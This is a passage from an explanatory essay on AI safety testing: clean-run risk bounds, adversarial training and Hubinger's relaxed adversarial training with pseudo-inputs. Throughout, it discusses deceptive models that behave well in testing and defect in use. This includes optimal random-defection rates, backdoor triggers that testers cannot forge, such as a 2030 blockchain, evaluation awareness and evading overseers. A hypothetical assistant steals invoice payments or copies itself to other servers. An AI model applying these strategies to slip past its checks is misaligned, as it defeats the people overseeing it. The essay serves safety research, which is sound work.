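On that assumption, a year-long search finds the first 24 failures, and a search a thousand times as long finds only ten more. Suppose the developers repair all 24 and then release the model. The world is many times more complex than any training procedure, so use of the model amounts to a much larger search. If it is a million times larger, it exposes about 20 failures that nobody has seen, and in a high-stakes setting one of them is enough to cause a catastrophe.

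The doubling is Christiano's illustration, not a measurement. Real failures may be easier to fix if many share a cause, because fixing one then fixes others. The Redwood classifiers give this some support, since training on earlier attacks made later ones take longer, but the exploding eyes still got through. Christiano concluded that researchers need to make the adversary's job easier, and he considered this more important than the other difficulties of adversarial training, such as the possibility that it never converges.

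### What a clean test run supports

Hubinger derives his formula for the risk that remains after testers search and find no failures by assuming that p, the unknown chance of failure at each step, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 (a uniform prior).

For a given p, the probability of k clean steps in a row is (1 − p)ᵏ. Averaged over all values of p, this becomes

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

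So m clean test steps have probability 1/(m+1), and m clean test steps followed by n clean steps in use have probability 1/(m+n+1). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that use stays clean, given that testing was clean. The risk is whatever remains:

$$1-\frac{m+1}{m+n+1} = \frac{n}{m+n+1}$$

The risk is about 50 percent when testing and use are equally long, and about 1 percent when there are a hundred test steps for every step in use. A product that will take a billion steps would therefore need a hundred billion clean test steps to reduce the risk to 1 percent.

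The uniform prior is open to dispute because it treats a failure rate between 80 and 90 percent as just as likely as one between 0 and 10 percent. That is too pessimistic for a model that developers already have good reason to trust. A second argument uses no prior. If p were larger than 3/m, m steps without a failure would happen less than 5 percent of the time. After such a run, testers can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that p is below 3/m.

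Supporting a failure rate below one in a million requires three million steps without a failure. At Redwood's labelling costs, that would come to about $1 million for a filter on one-sentence story endings. This expense is one reason some researchers try to estimate the probability of a failure without observing one.

### A model that defects at random

These calculations treat p as a fixed property that testers are trying to discover. A deceptive model, one that behaves well in training to pursue another goal later, could control p.

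Ziegler connects this to the two things his team measured. The failure rate on ordinary prompts roughly corresponds to the risk from a model that can't tell testing from use and misbehaves at random, so rarely that it will probably get through the tests. The difficulty of finding failures on unusual inputs corresponds to the risk from a model that waits for a clear sign that testing is over. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, suggested a third strategy, in which the model steers the world into a situation that testers have never seen and misbehaves there. Ziegler answered that the steering would itself be unacceptable, and that the checker should catch it then. The checker would then have to recognize a harmful purpose in steps that may look harmless.

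The random strategy has a limit that anyone can calculate. Suppose the model misbehaves at each step with probability q, and that testers catch any misbehavior during the m test steps. To succeed, the model has to stay clean throughout testing and then misbehave at least once in the n steps of use:

$$P(\text{success}) = (1-q)^m\left[1-(1-q)^n\right]$$

Let s = (1 − q)ⁿ, the probability that the model never misbehaves during use. When m = n, the formula becomes s(1 − s), which has a maximum of 1/4 at s = 1/2. If testing and use each last a million steps, this maximum corresponds to misbehaving about once in 1.4 million steps. When m = 100n, the formula becomes s¹⁰⁰(1 − s), which has a maximum of about 0.004 at s = 100/101.

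These limits are lower than the risks from the uniform prior because a model using the best strategy is often caught. With m = n, testers catch it half the time. Among models that pass, the fraction that later misbehave is n/(m+n), nearly the same as Hubinger's figure for an unknown failure rate.

The limit of 1/4 therefore holds if developers treat misbehavior they catch as a reason to stop. It no longer applies if they retrain the model and test again until a run shows no misbehavior, because a deceptive model gets another attempt each time.

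### Models that can tell a test from use

Both calculations assume that test steps and deployment steps come from the same distribution. A model that can tell them apart has a separate failure rate for each, and a clean test run constrains only the rate in testing. Such a model could behave perfectly in testing, then misbehave as soon as it sees a date later than any in its training data. It would pass a test of any length, so its chance of success is close to 1 rather than 1/4.

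More testing of the same kind does not help against a model that misbehaves only when it detects a sign that it is in real use. Developers would have to make the tests indistinguishable from use, or find the sign that triggers the behavior. Researchers have planted hidden behaviors of this kind, called backdoors, in language models and found that some survive safety training.

There is now evidence on whether models notice tests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, published a study of training against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained models to reason about a written set of rules against such actions before acting. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, OpenAI's o3 model reduced its rate of covert actions from 13 percent to 0.4 percent.

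The reduction is large, and it carried over to situations the model had not been trained on. In that respect it is better evidence than Redwood's doubled attack time. The model still took a covert action in one of every 250 attempts, but the evaluations were designed to tempt it, so this is not the rate to expect in ordinary use. The same training largely stopped another model from pursuing a hidden goal that researchers had trained into it, but further attacks still brought out misbehavior.

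The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they were probably being tested. The researchers also found causal evidence that this awareness reduces covert actions, and they could not rule out that it explains part of the measured reduction. The 0.4 percent rate therefore comes from tests that the model may have recognized, and the rate in use could be higher by an amount the study does not determine. The evaluations also did not cover kinds of misbehavior that their designers had not thought of.

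Automating the work does not remove this last limit. In Anthropic's August 2026 paper on automated researchers, AI systems work on mitigating known alignment failures. Automation may make repairs faster and cheaper, but success against a known failure doesn't show how many others remain undiscovered.

The adversary may even know about a failure and be unable to produce it. Ziegler and colleagues imagine an adversary who inspects a model's weights and learns that the model misbehaves whenever SHA-256, a standard scrambling function, turns its input into a number that starts with 80 zero bits. The adversary knows that the model is unacceptable but would have great trouble finding an input that proves it. The example is contrived, and it is flawed because only about one input in 10²⁴ meets the condition, so ordinary use would not trigger the failure by chance either.

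In another example from the Redwood team, which avoids the flaw, the model misbehaves when it sees a valid Bitcoin blockchain long enough to show that the year is 2030. The blockchain is a public record that takes an enormous amount of computation to extend, so no tester can forge several years of it in advance. Adversarial training that requires a concrete input cannot use this one until 2030, when it will exist and anyone will be able to copy it into a prompt.

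## Pseudo-inputs, or failures that are described and not produced

A pseudo-input describes a class of inputs without supplying a member of that class. For example, a tester can write "an input that contains a valid Bitcoin blockchain reaching 2030" even though no tester can forge one. In relaxed adversarial training, the adversary may submit pseudo-inputs as well as concrete inputs. An overseer, which can be a person or a system, judges whether the model would misbehave on an input that fits the description. If so, training penalizes the model.

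### Why more attacks can mean a shorter proof

The idea grew out of a February 2018 post in which Christiano looked for a way to apply verification to a property that nobody can write down. He starts with the adversary's task of finding one input on which the model behaves badly. The opposite task is to show that no such input exists. The most direct way is to show that the model behaves well on every input, one at a time, but there are exponentially many.

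Verification methods shorten this list by giving the adversary more options. That sounds backwards, but a small puzzle shows how it works. Take 30 switches, each showing +1 or −1, and try to prove that no setting makes every pair of switches differ. Checking every setting means going through about a billion cases. If S is the sum of the n switches, however, the number of pairs that differ is

$$D = \frac{n^2 - S^2}{4}$$

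A square is never negative, so D is at most 900/4 = 225. There are 435 pairs, so they can't all differ, which completes the proof.

The proof is short because it ignores most facts about switches. With three switches, the sum S is always odd, so it can never be 0. The proof allows S = 0 and gives a bound of 2.25 differing pairs, when the real maximum is 2. In effect, the adversary may use settings that don't exist, but the claim is loose enough that the 2.25 bound still proves it.

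Mathematicians call this a sum-of-squares proof. The adversary's counterpart is a pseudodistribution, a set of averages that passes every test the proof method can apply, whether or not any real mixture of settings has those averages. For three switches, one pseudodistribution has each pair differing 75 percent of the time. That makes an average of 2.25 differing pairs, but no setting of the switches has more than two. Interval bounds similarly let the adversary choose activations that no input produces.

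These methods all need a property stated mathematically, but Christiano's proposal is meant to work without one. He starts with an outside checker that can recognize a catastrophe from an actual input and output. Developers then extend the checker to judge the larger set of attacks as well, and build an adversary to search that set.

The result would no longer be a theorem. Christiano writes that the proof would have "a subtle statistical interpretation" instead of being a traditional certificate, but he doesn't elaborate. He plausibly means that we would gain confidence because a capable adversary searched and found nothing, and because the extended checker was right wherever people could test it. Neither amounts to proof, although the search would cover inputs that no one can produce.

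### What the set of descriptions must allow

Christiano later stated two requirements for pseudo-inputs, which Hubinger quotes in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. First, it must still be "easy enough" for the model never to behave unacceptably on any pseudo-input. Second, if the model does behave unacceptably on some pseudo-input, the adversary must be able to find such a pseudo-input easily.

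The requirements conflict. If the adversary may submit only concrete inputs, a good model faces no extra difficulty, but the adversary can't submit the 2030 blockchain. If it may submit any description, its task is trivial. Hubinger's example is "a distribution over inputs that would cause the agent to want to kill everyone". This description guarantees the failure, so even a perfectly safe model fails on it, and training can't change that. Christiano's framework excludes this description but allows "an input that contains X". The difference seems to be that anyone can check whether an input contains X without knowing anything about the model.

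Interval bounds make the adversary's task easy, but nobody has a similar calculation for descriptions in English. The adversary has to search for pseudo-inputs and may miss one on which the model fails.

A reader of Hubinger's post thought the adversary might have a harder task than the model, because proposing a dangerous situation is usually much harder than recognizing one when it arrives. After talking with Hubinger, the reader offered a partial answer. If a model checks for a particular cue, something inside it must already represent that cue, so an adversary that can see inside the model can read off the cue instead of inventing it.

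This answer doesn't cover a model that would turn dangerous only after it learned something new or had more time to think, which Hubinger calls suboptimality alignment. Such a model has no plan yet for the adversary to read.

### The model as its own adversary

Hubinger turned the proposal into a training penalty. Let M be the model, a function from inputs to actions. Amplification is any operation that turns M into a more capable overseer, Amp(M). In the version Hubinger mostly has in mind, Amp(M) is a person who can consult M while answering questions. Let X_pseudo be the set of allowed pseudo-inputs, and let α be one of them.

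The amplified model first acts as the adversary:

$$\mathrm{Adv}(M) = \mathrm{Amp}(M)(\text{“On which pseudo-input is } M \text{ likeliest to act unacceptably?”})$$

It then acts as the checker, answering 1 for yes and 0 for no:

$$C(M,\alpha) = \mathrm{Amp}(M)(\text{“Is } M \text{ unacceptable on } \alpha\text{?”})$$

The penalty is the checker's verdict on the adversary's proposal:

$$L_M = C(M, \mathrm{Adv}(M))$$

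Suppose M is an assistant that pays a company's invoices, and it has a hidden tendency to send the money elsewhere once it sees a 2030 blockchain. A person examines the assistant with the assistant's own help and proposes "an input that contains a valid blockchain reaching 2030". The same person, with the same help, answers yes to the second question, so the penalty is 1. The trainer adjusts the weights and the process repeats. The penalty stays at 0 once the adversary's best proposal no longer gets a yes.

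The same model, M, is the system under test, part of the adversary and part of the judge. Hubinger's reason is that an amplified M should have all the information M has, including which cues affect M's behavior. But this also means that a misaligned M helps to judge itself.

Like interval bounds, this yes-or-no version can reject a good model but not pass a bad one, under three very strong assumptions: X_pseudo includes the description "the input is exactly x" for every possible x, the adversary always finds a failing pseudo-input when there is one, and the checker is always right. A penalty of 0 then gives a worst-case guarantee that no input makes the model misbehave. Adding broader descriptions preserves this guarantee because it can only create more ways to fail, though it can make the method reject a good model.

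### Weighting descriptions by probability

Hubinger objected to this version because someone has to define X_pseudo to exclude descriptions on which any model would fail, and with very general pseudo-inputs there may be no natural place to draw that boundary. He also thought a yes-or-no boundary was the wrong kind of constraint, because developers care much more about situations that are likely to come up.

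His solution treats a pseudo-input as a predicate, a test that every input either passes or fails. With x drawn from the deployment distribution (the inputs the model will meet in use, with their probabilities), he approximates the chance of unacceptable behavior as

$$P(C(M,x)) \;\approx\; \max_{\alpha \in X_{\text{pseudo}}} \; P(\alpha(x)) \cdot P(C(M,x) \mid \alpha(x))$$

C(M, x) means that the model M behaves unacceptably on the input x. The first factor is the probability that an input fits the description, and the second is the probability that M behaves unacceptably on an input that fits.

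Suppose one in 10,000 of the invoice assistant's inputs will contain a 2030 blockchain, and the assistant misbehaves on 90 percent of those. The product is 0.0001 × 0.9, or 9 in 100,000. Christiano's framework had to forbid the description "an input that would make the model want to kill everyone." For that description, the second factor is 1 for every model, but the first is practically zero for a safe model, so the product is too. A safe model can therefore pass even if the adversary may use any description. Hubinger removes the boundary between allowed and forbidden descriptions by making unlikely ones count for little.

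The amplified model supplies these probabilities as well, by answering questions of the form "What is the probability of A conditional on B?" Call its estimates P_M. The new penalty is

$$L_M = P_M(\alpha^*(x)) \cdot P_M(C(M,x) \mid \alpha^*(x)), \qquad \alpha^* = \mathrm{Adv}(M)$$

Asking for probabilities here poses a technical problem, because what a fixed program does on a fixed input is a matter of logic, and probability theory doesn't in general assign probabilities to logical statements. Hubinger suggests asking instead for the price of a contract that pays $1 if the input fits the description and the model misbehaves on it, and refunds the buyer in full if the input doesn't fit. For the invoice assistant, the break-even price is 90 cents, which corresponds to the second factor, 0.9.

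The inputs a model receives in deployment also depend partly on what the model does. One reader considered an adversary that proposes a situation the model itself would bring about, such as "an input that arrives after the model has copied itself to another company's servers". The penalty trains the model not to copy itself, so such inputs become improbable, the product falls, and the adversary stops proposing them. Without the penalty, the tendency could return. The reader called this a faint worry and suggested asking what would happen if developers stopped training now and deployed the current model, because the answer doesn't depend on what the adversary is about to propose.

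The penalty also measures the risk from a single input, not from the whole period of use. Hubinger mentions an alternative, which is to treat deployment as a definite set of inputs and consider whether any of them fits the description. This is closer to what matters when a single failure is a catastrophe.

### Why the maximum is too low

The approximation sign in Hubinger's formula hides an error that always goes the same way. Multiplying the two factors gives the probability that an input fits the description and the model misbehaves on it. This can't exceed the probability that the model misbehaves at all:

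$$P(\alpha)\cdot P(C \mid \alpha) \;=\; P(\alpha \text{ and } C) \;\le\; P(C)$$

The inequality holds for every α, so maximizing over α still gives a lower bound on the risk. A certificate needs an upper bound.

The error can be large. Suppose a model has 1,000 separate failure modes, each with its own trigger, and each trigger appears in one input in a million. The model then misbehaves on about one input in 1,000. If each pseudo-input describes only one trigger, the largest product is one in a million. A developer who used that product as the failure rate would expect a 0.1 percent chance of at least one failure over 1,000 inputs, when the true chance is about 63 percent.

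The maximum is also a poor guide to progress. Removing 500 of the failure modes halves the true risk, but the maximum stays at one in a million until the last mode is gone. A developer willing to tolerate a risk of one in 100,000 would never have started removing them, because the maximum was already below that.

Enlarging the set of attacks produced an upper bound for images, but it doesn't here. An image certificate concerns the single worst input, so adding impossible inputs can only make the worst case look worse. Hubinger's formula concerns the combined probability of all failures. Each description captures some part of that total, so adding descriptions can bring the largest part closer to the total but never above it. The probability version is also no longer a worst-case claim, because an input that the deployment distribution leaves out doesn't count, even if the model would behave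 catastrophically on it.

An upper bound is available, but it takes a list of descriptions instead of one. If every failing input fits at least one of the descriptions α₁ to α_k, then

$$P(C) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} P(\alpha_i)\cdot P(C \mid \alpha_i) \;\le\; k \cdot \max_i \, P(\alpha_i)\cdot P(C\mid\alpha_i)$$

In the example, the sum is 1,000 times one in a million, which is the true risk of one in 1,000. So the maximum is too low by at most a factor of k, and a developer who knew k could correct for it. But Hubinger's adversary reports a single description, and the procedure doesn't show how many would be needed to cover every failure. A developer can always complete the list by adding "any input that fits none of the above", but then has to estimate how often the model misbehaves on those inputs, which is the problem of unknown failures again.

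### When the maximum is exact

Hubinger claimed in a footnote that his approximation is exact if and only if some allowed pseudo-input matches the failures perfectly, meaning that the model misbehaves on exactly the inputs that fit the description. A commenter pointed out that a perfect match is sufficient but not necessary. For example, the description "any input" has probability 1, and the chance of misbehavior given that description is the overall chance of misbehavior, so the product of the two is exact.

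The commenter's condition is that a pseudo-input that achieves the maximum must include every failing input. It may include any number of harmless inputs too. The reason is visible in the inequality above: the product misses only those failures that don't fit the description, so if there are none, it misses nothing. (Failures with zero probability in deployment make no difference either way.)

For the model with 1,000 failure modes, the products come out as follows.

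| Pseudo-input | Chance that an input fits | Chance of misbehavior if it fits | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains trigger number 1 | 0.000001 | 1 | 0.000001 |
| Contains any of the 1,000 triggers | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Has a common feature that all the triggers share | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Any input | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| An input on which the model is unacceptable | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |

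Describing only one trigger gives too low a figure. Describing a feature that all the triggers share is useful because the adversary can do it without identifying the triggers themselves. If every trigger contains a date after 2029, for instance, the description "an input with a date after 2029" is enough, even if the model behaves well on 99 percent of such inputs.

The last two descriptions give the right number and no help in finding it. Hubinger allows "an input on which the model is unacceptable" as a pseudo-input, because the probabilities have removed the need to forbid it. Given that description, misbehavior is certain, so the second factor is 1 and the penalty becomes

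$$L_M = P_M(C(M,x))$$

This is a direct request for the probability that the model misbehaves in use. So is "any input", since its first factor is 1. In both cases the adversary contributes nothing, and the amplified model has to work out the answer alone. Christiano had considered getting a good adversary the most fundamental obstacle. Hubinger acknowledges that his version moves much of that difficulty to the probability estimates, and that "the work still has to happen somewhere". If the description doesn't contain the information about where the model fails, the estimator has to discover it.

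He gives two reasons for keeping an adversary anyway. Developers can restrict X_pseudo to descriptions that are easy to check, which forces the adversary to present its case in a usable form. They can also train the adversary directly by rewarding it when the estimated chance of misbehavior given its description is high.

That reward, however, leaves out how likely the description is. An adversary trained on it would prefer a one-in-a-billion situation in which the model certainly misbehaves to a one-in-1,000 situation in which it misbehaves half the time. The penalty would be one in a billion for the first and one in 2,000 for the second. Rewarding the adversary for the probability of the situation multiplied by the probability of misbehavior in it would avoid this.

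Hubinger also considers making the adversary a separate system, so that a misaligned model doesn't help to choose its own tests. Developers would then have to ensure that the adversary is itself acceptable, which might be easier if its task is narrow. His example is a theorem prover that looks for proofs of the form "if α is true, there is an input on which M is unacceptable", and gets a higher reward when α is more probable. For the invoice assistant, α could be "someone extends the Bitcoin blockchain to 2030". The proof would establish the failure without anyone producing the blockchain. But a theorem prover can only reason about unacceptable behavior if somebody has defined it formally, so this variant again requires the specification that Christiano's relaxation was supposed to make unnecessary.

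Even an exact formula gives the true risk only if the estimates in it are accurate. If P_M is too high, training penalizes a good model and hurts performance, while if it is too low, a dangerous model passes. Hubinger therefore requires that whenever P_M puts the risk below some threshold, the real risk is below it too. He hopes to achieve this by starting the estimator out highly uncertain, so that a model gets a low estimate only if it is transparent enough that the overseer can tell they would have noticed a problem.

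## When a set of pseudo-inputs is sound and when it is too strict

As with image certificates, a pseudo-input scheme is sound if every model that would behave unacceptably on some real input is flagged on at least one pseudo-input. It is conservative if it also flags some models that have no such input. Both properties depend on which descriptions the adversary may submit, how well it searches them and how often the overseer is right.

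They also depend on how the overseer interprets Hubinger's question of whether a model is unacceptable on a description. On the existence reading, the answer is yes only if some real input fits the description and makes the model misbehave. On the conditional reading, the overseer supposes that an input fits and answers yes if the model could then misbehave. When no real input fits the description, the answer is always no on the existence reading but can still be yes on the conditional reading.

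For example, suppose the invoice assistant sends money to a thief as soon as it sees an odd perfect number written out with its prime factors, which make the number easy to check. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does. All the known ones are even, and nobody knows whether an odd one exists. If none exists, no input triggers the theft, and the assistant behaves acceptably on every input. A sound scheme must still flag the assistant because an odd perfect number might exist. We can't tell whether the flag is a false alarm until someone settles that question.

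Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* raises the general case, in which a model can make its misbehavior depend on something nobody knows to be possible. This defeats any adversary that must first prove that a fitting input exists. The existence reading never flags a safe model if the overseer is right, but it can require the overseer to decide whether a situation is possible when nobody can. The conditional reading is the true relaxation because it drops the requirement that the situation be possible, much as interval bounds drop the requirement that some input produce the activations.

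Most developers would want to catch the assistant in the example even if no input could ever meet its hidden condition for theft, because having such a condition is alarming in itself. A false alarm in the formal sense can therefore still provide useful information about a model, although an image network's failure on an impossible activation does not reveal a comparable problem.

### Three sets of descriptions

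The narrowest set contains only descriptions of the form "the input is exactly x". In principle this set is ideal, since every x exists, the two readings agree, and the scheme flags a model if and only if it has a real failure. The set even includes the string that holds a valid blockchain reaching 2030, because that string exists whether or not anyone can compute it. But an adversary can submit only strings it can write down, so in practice the scheme misses every failure whose trigger the adversary can't produce. The adversary also does nearly all the work, since the overseer only runs the model and checks the output.

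A flag can still be irrelevant. An attacker with enough computing power may find a string of gibberish that makes a well-behaved language model print something terrible. That is a failure if the guarantee is supposed to cover every possible input, but it may not count as one under Christiano's 2016 plausibility standard.

Descriptions of the form "an input that contains X" let the adversary cover things it can name but not produce. They still miss failures triggered by an X the adversary doesn't think of, and failures whose trigger isn't a particular item in the input. For example, an assistant might steal once the payments in its history pass a certain total, or once nobody has replied to it for a month. X could be the complete history in which this happens, but then the adversary has to write out that history, which makes it a concrete input.

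This set also produces two kinds of false alarm. First, X may be impossible, as an odd perfect number may be. Second, the overseer may misjudge a possible X. The adversary names X and the overseer infers what the model would do, but the overseer sees only part of the input and may fill in the rest badly. For example, given "an input that contains flawless forged proof that a supplier has changed banks", a safe assistant would make an honest mistake and pay the forger, but an overseer who imagines the payment may call it theft.

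The widest set allows every description, including "a situation that would make the model want to cause harm". It misses nothing, but the adversary doesn't help the overseer on either reading. On the conditional reading, every model is flagged. On the existence reading, a safe model passes because no input fits the description, but to establish that, the overseer has to find out whether anything would make the model want to cause harm, which was the original problem.

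The middle set is hard to keep separate from the widest one. Christiano's restriction seems to require that anyone can check for X without knowing about the model. But a program P could run an exact copy of the model on a string, apply an automatic checker and print 1 if the behavior is unacceptable. If X is "an input that contains a string on which P prints 1", anyone can check for X by running P. X also describes the model's own failures, and on the conditional reading every model fails on it. Banning such programs would require a test for whether a program is a disguised copy of the model. This supports Hubinger's suspicion that the boundary is not a natural one to enforce.

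### The image proof, premise by premise

An image certificate is valid only if the enlarged set contains every attack. Interval bounds guarantee this by arithmetic, so nobody has to know what an attack might look like. With pseudo-inputs, someone has to argue that every real failure fits a description the adversary will actually propose, and that argument depends on the particular model and adversary.

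Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives reason to doubt such arguments. Its plan includes adversarial training, but it warns that the search may never "bottom out" in a robust system and may only fix one kind of attack that is easy to discover. It also acknowledges that a deceptive system could fail only on inputs that are hard to synthesize. As a relaxation for that case, it suggests generating internal activations artificially, which avoids descriptions in words.

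The image proof also needs a formal property. "The right label scores highest" compares numbers, so it means the same thing at an impossible activation as at a real one. But an overseer's idea of unacceptable behavior comes from cases that somebody could show it, and it has to extend that idea to cases that nobody can produce. Developers can run the model a thousand times on an input they can produce and count the failures. Hubinger points out that the overseer cannot sample this way from inputs that contain, for example, the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has yet factored.

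He gives two reasons why the extension might work anyway. First, the overseer only has to estimate how likely the model is to misbehave on such inputs, not know everything about them. Second, a feature that the model doesn't represent or can't test for shouldn't change its behavior, so the overseer can ignore it. The model recognizes the remaining features, and an overseer built by amplifying the model should recognize them too. This second argument seems right for a model that misbehaves only when it detects a particular cue. It is weaker in cases of suboptimality alignment, where the model doesn't yet represent the feature that matters.

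When an image verifier raises a false alarm over an impossible activation, it can split the input region, as with the two-unit network, and enough splits eliminate the impossible states. An overseer can split descriptions too. It can divide "an input with a date after 2029" into one description with a valid blockchain and another without, and the narrower descriptions may be easier to judge. But the overseer has no finite list of cases that would complete the splitting, and it can't calculate whether a description fits no possible input.

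### A million descriptions

Suppose an overseer examining a safe model gives a wrong answer on one pseudo-input in 10,000, which would be an excellent record for a person. A set of a million pseudo-inputs would then produce about 100 false alarms, and under the yes-or-no penalty one is enough to reject the model. If the errors are independent, the figures are as follows.

| Overseer's error rate on a safe model | Expected false alarms in a million | Chance that the safe model passes |
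|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | practically 0 |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Confirming the rate in the last row would take about 300 million test questions without an error, by the 3/m rule for clean test runs. The questions would also need known answers, and a pseudo-input has no known answer when nobody can produce an input that fits it.

An adversary that submitted 100 descriptions at random would find one of the mistakes only about 1 percent of the time. But the adversary searches for descriptions that get a yes, and on a safe model the only such descriptions are the overseer's errors. Training it to search better therefore makes it better at finding those 100 cases. So whether the overseer is wrong anywhere matters much more than its average error rate. The scheme needs a worst-case guarantee for the overseer before it can give one for the model.

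Attacks of this type already exist against ordinary safety filters. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) studies inputs that an attacker builds to make a guardrail, a model that screens images and text for dangerous content, classify safe material as unsafe. The evaluation includes ten generic questions, such as "What does this image depict?", and requests that a language model writes to resemble what real users would ask about the specific image. An overseer of pseudo-inputs has more room for error than a guardrail because it receives only a description instead of a complete image.

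A second overseer could review each flag. If its errors were independent of the first's, 100 false alarms would shrink to 0.01. But the errors may well not be independent, because two overseers that learned from similar examples would probably make some of the same mistakes, as the image networks of Szegedy and colleagues did.

Hubinger's probability weighting helps more. If each of the 100 mistaken descriptions fits one input in a billion, none can add more than one in a billion to the penalty, so even together they stay below a threshold of one in a million. False alarms then matter only in situations that come up fairly often, where developers are more likely to have real examples for correcting the overseer. However, real failures that add equally little to the penalty also fall below the threshold.

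Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), which proposes estimating the probability of catastrophic behavior without finding a catastrophic input, identifies a related limit. A deceptive model will occasionally slip during testing, which should make its estimated risk higher than a benign model's. But a benign model may also set off the checker by accident. If both models trigger accidental flags on one input in a billion, and the deceptive model also slips on one in a trillion, they score 1.000 and 1.001 in a billion, and no realistic estimate could tell them apart. The Center expects deceptive models to stand out because catastrophic actions are too complicated to happen by chance. That is a good reason to think a benign model rarely causes a catastrophe by accident, but a checker could still mistake a harmless action for a catastrophic one, which the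 paper lists among the unsolved problems with its checker.

Errors in the other direction are more dangerous. Learning theory typically guarantees success on all but a small fraction ε of cases, and treats that fraction as scattered at random. The UK AI Security Institute's alignment team notes in its research agenda that, in the worst case for safety, an advanced model could strategically control where the failures fall. An overseer that misses one real failure in 10,000 would be good enough against a clumsy model, but it may catch nothing if the model knows which failures the overseer misses.

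### Forbidding impossible situations

Many false alarms concern situations that can't arise, so one remedy is to accept a flag only when the situation can arise. The Alignment Research Center's paper contains one argument for this remedy and one against it. Both are about internal activations, but they also apply to descriptions.

Suppose a model checks its own consistency by computing a quantity twice and doing something drastic if the results differ. The results never differ on a real input, but a method that allows impossible combinations of activations assigns some probability to a mismatch, so it estimates a risk of drastic action where there is none. The estimate can be arbitrarily far from what the model does.

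The argument against uses a collection of programs. Half of them never fail, and each of the others fails on exactly one of N possible inputs. Nobody can efficiently tell which kind a given program is. For a program picked at random, the sensible estimate of the failure rate is

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{N}+\frac{1}{2}\cdot 0=\frac{1}{2N}$$

A method restricted to real inputs cannot give this answer. Its estimate can be above zero only if it puts some weight on a failing input, and it can't determine whether one exists. It will therefore generally estimate zero for every program, including the half that fail. So a rule against impossible situations can make a conservative method unsound. The Center's researchers conclude that estimates shouldn't correspond to any actual mixture of activations, and they mention sum-of-squares methods, the source of Christiano's pseudodistributions, as an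 example.

### Proposing against checking

The objection that proposing a dangerous situation is harder than recognizing one combines the difficulty of constructing an input with the difficulty of thinking of what it should contain. In the RSA-2048 example, nobody can currently find the factors, but a model can check them with one multiplication. A pseudo-input completely removes the difficulty of construction, because one can write "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" without computing them. Someone still has to think of RSA-2048, out of all the conditions that might trigger a model's catastrophic behavior.

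Hubinger's answer relies on the overseer's initial uncertainty. The adversary only has to point to a failure that the understood parts of the model don't rule out, without finding the true condition, and for an opaque model almost any failure qualifies. This strict test makes proposing pseudo-inputs easy, but an opaque model that happens to be safe also fails it.

The Alignment Research Center replies that an estimate of the failure rate can use the information available during training. For example, a model might misbehave on any input that solves a logic puzzle with 100 conditions, each of which excludes one answer in eight. If the puzzle is random, a fair estimate of the failure rate is (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 in a million, and calculating it doesn't require finding a solution. The estimate is much too low if training selected the puzzle because it has many solutions. But in that case the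 training process had the information needed to make that selection, which proves that a computationally feasible process can have it. The Center hopes to start with an estimate that treats the model as random and update it alongside training, using everything that went into producing the model.

No one has yet carried this out for a realistic model, and when the paper appeared its estimates had not beaten simpler sampling methods. *Eliciting bad contexts*, a January 2025 post by Irving, Bloom and Korbak, treats proposing as a research problem of its own. The task is to find a context in which a given model would misbehave. They presume that a solution has to look inside the model, but anyone can confirm a success by running the model in the proposed context. This test rules out most false alarms, but it also excludes triggers that nobody can produce. If the search takes a lot of compute,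 developers could run it occasionally and use what it finds to train classifiers that need less. Irving, Bloom and Korbak counted the Center's work among the promising leads and conceded that no approach worked yet.

### Training a model to pass

Another commenter on Hubinger's post worried about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once people optimize for it. If the overseer's verdict is part of the training objective, training produces a model that appears acceptable to the overseer. Either the model really is acceptable, or training has made its bad behavior harder to detect.

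In a made-up example, 10 of 100 candidate models are dangerous, and an overseer flags nine of those 10 and none of the safe ones. If the developers discard the flagged models, one of the remaining 91 is dangerous, or 1.1 percent. If they instead train each flagged model until it passes, all 100 pass. Between one and 10 of them are then dangerous: one if training repaired all nine, and 10 if all nine learned to hide the danger. The developers can't tell how many are dangerous from the overseer's approval, because every model has it.

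Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns. He replied that the test has to work only until the model becomes deceptive. Before then, no model is trying to trick the overseer, and the danger is ordinary overfitting, in which training exploits accidental quirks of the signal. He considers that problem solvable. He also hoped to use the test to enforce a simpler condition that excludes deception, such as myopia, meaning that a model pursues only the immediate step and has no later goal that would give it a reason to deceive. Requiring myopia is deliberately conservative, since it rejects every safe model that plans ahead in exchange for easier verification.

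The reply depends on catching the model before it becomes deceptive, and nobody can be sure when that is. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research group FAR AI, says a system is more likely to exploit the model that oversees it if the overseer directly supplies the training signal, as in Hubinger's scheme, or if the system understands its own situation. The risk is lower for a tool whose output has little to do with what training optimizes, and the Google DeepMind paper suggests keeping some tools in that position. If developers plan to examine a model's internals after training, it may be prudent not to give the overseer the same tools during training. The later examination is then still informative, but the overseer is weaker and will miss more.

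Certified training doesn't have this difficulty. Training on interval bounds also optimizes a network to pass the test, but the bound is sound for every setting of the weights, so only a robust network can satisfy it. An overseer's judgment has no such guarantee, and training searches through settings of the weights on which nobody has tested the overseer.

### An adversary whose choice changes the answer

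A model's deployment distribution depends on what the adversary proposes in training, unlike the norm ball around an image, which stays the same whatever the attacker does. For the model that copies itself to another company's servers, the adversary may have no self-consistent choice.

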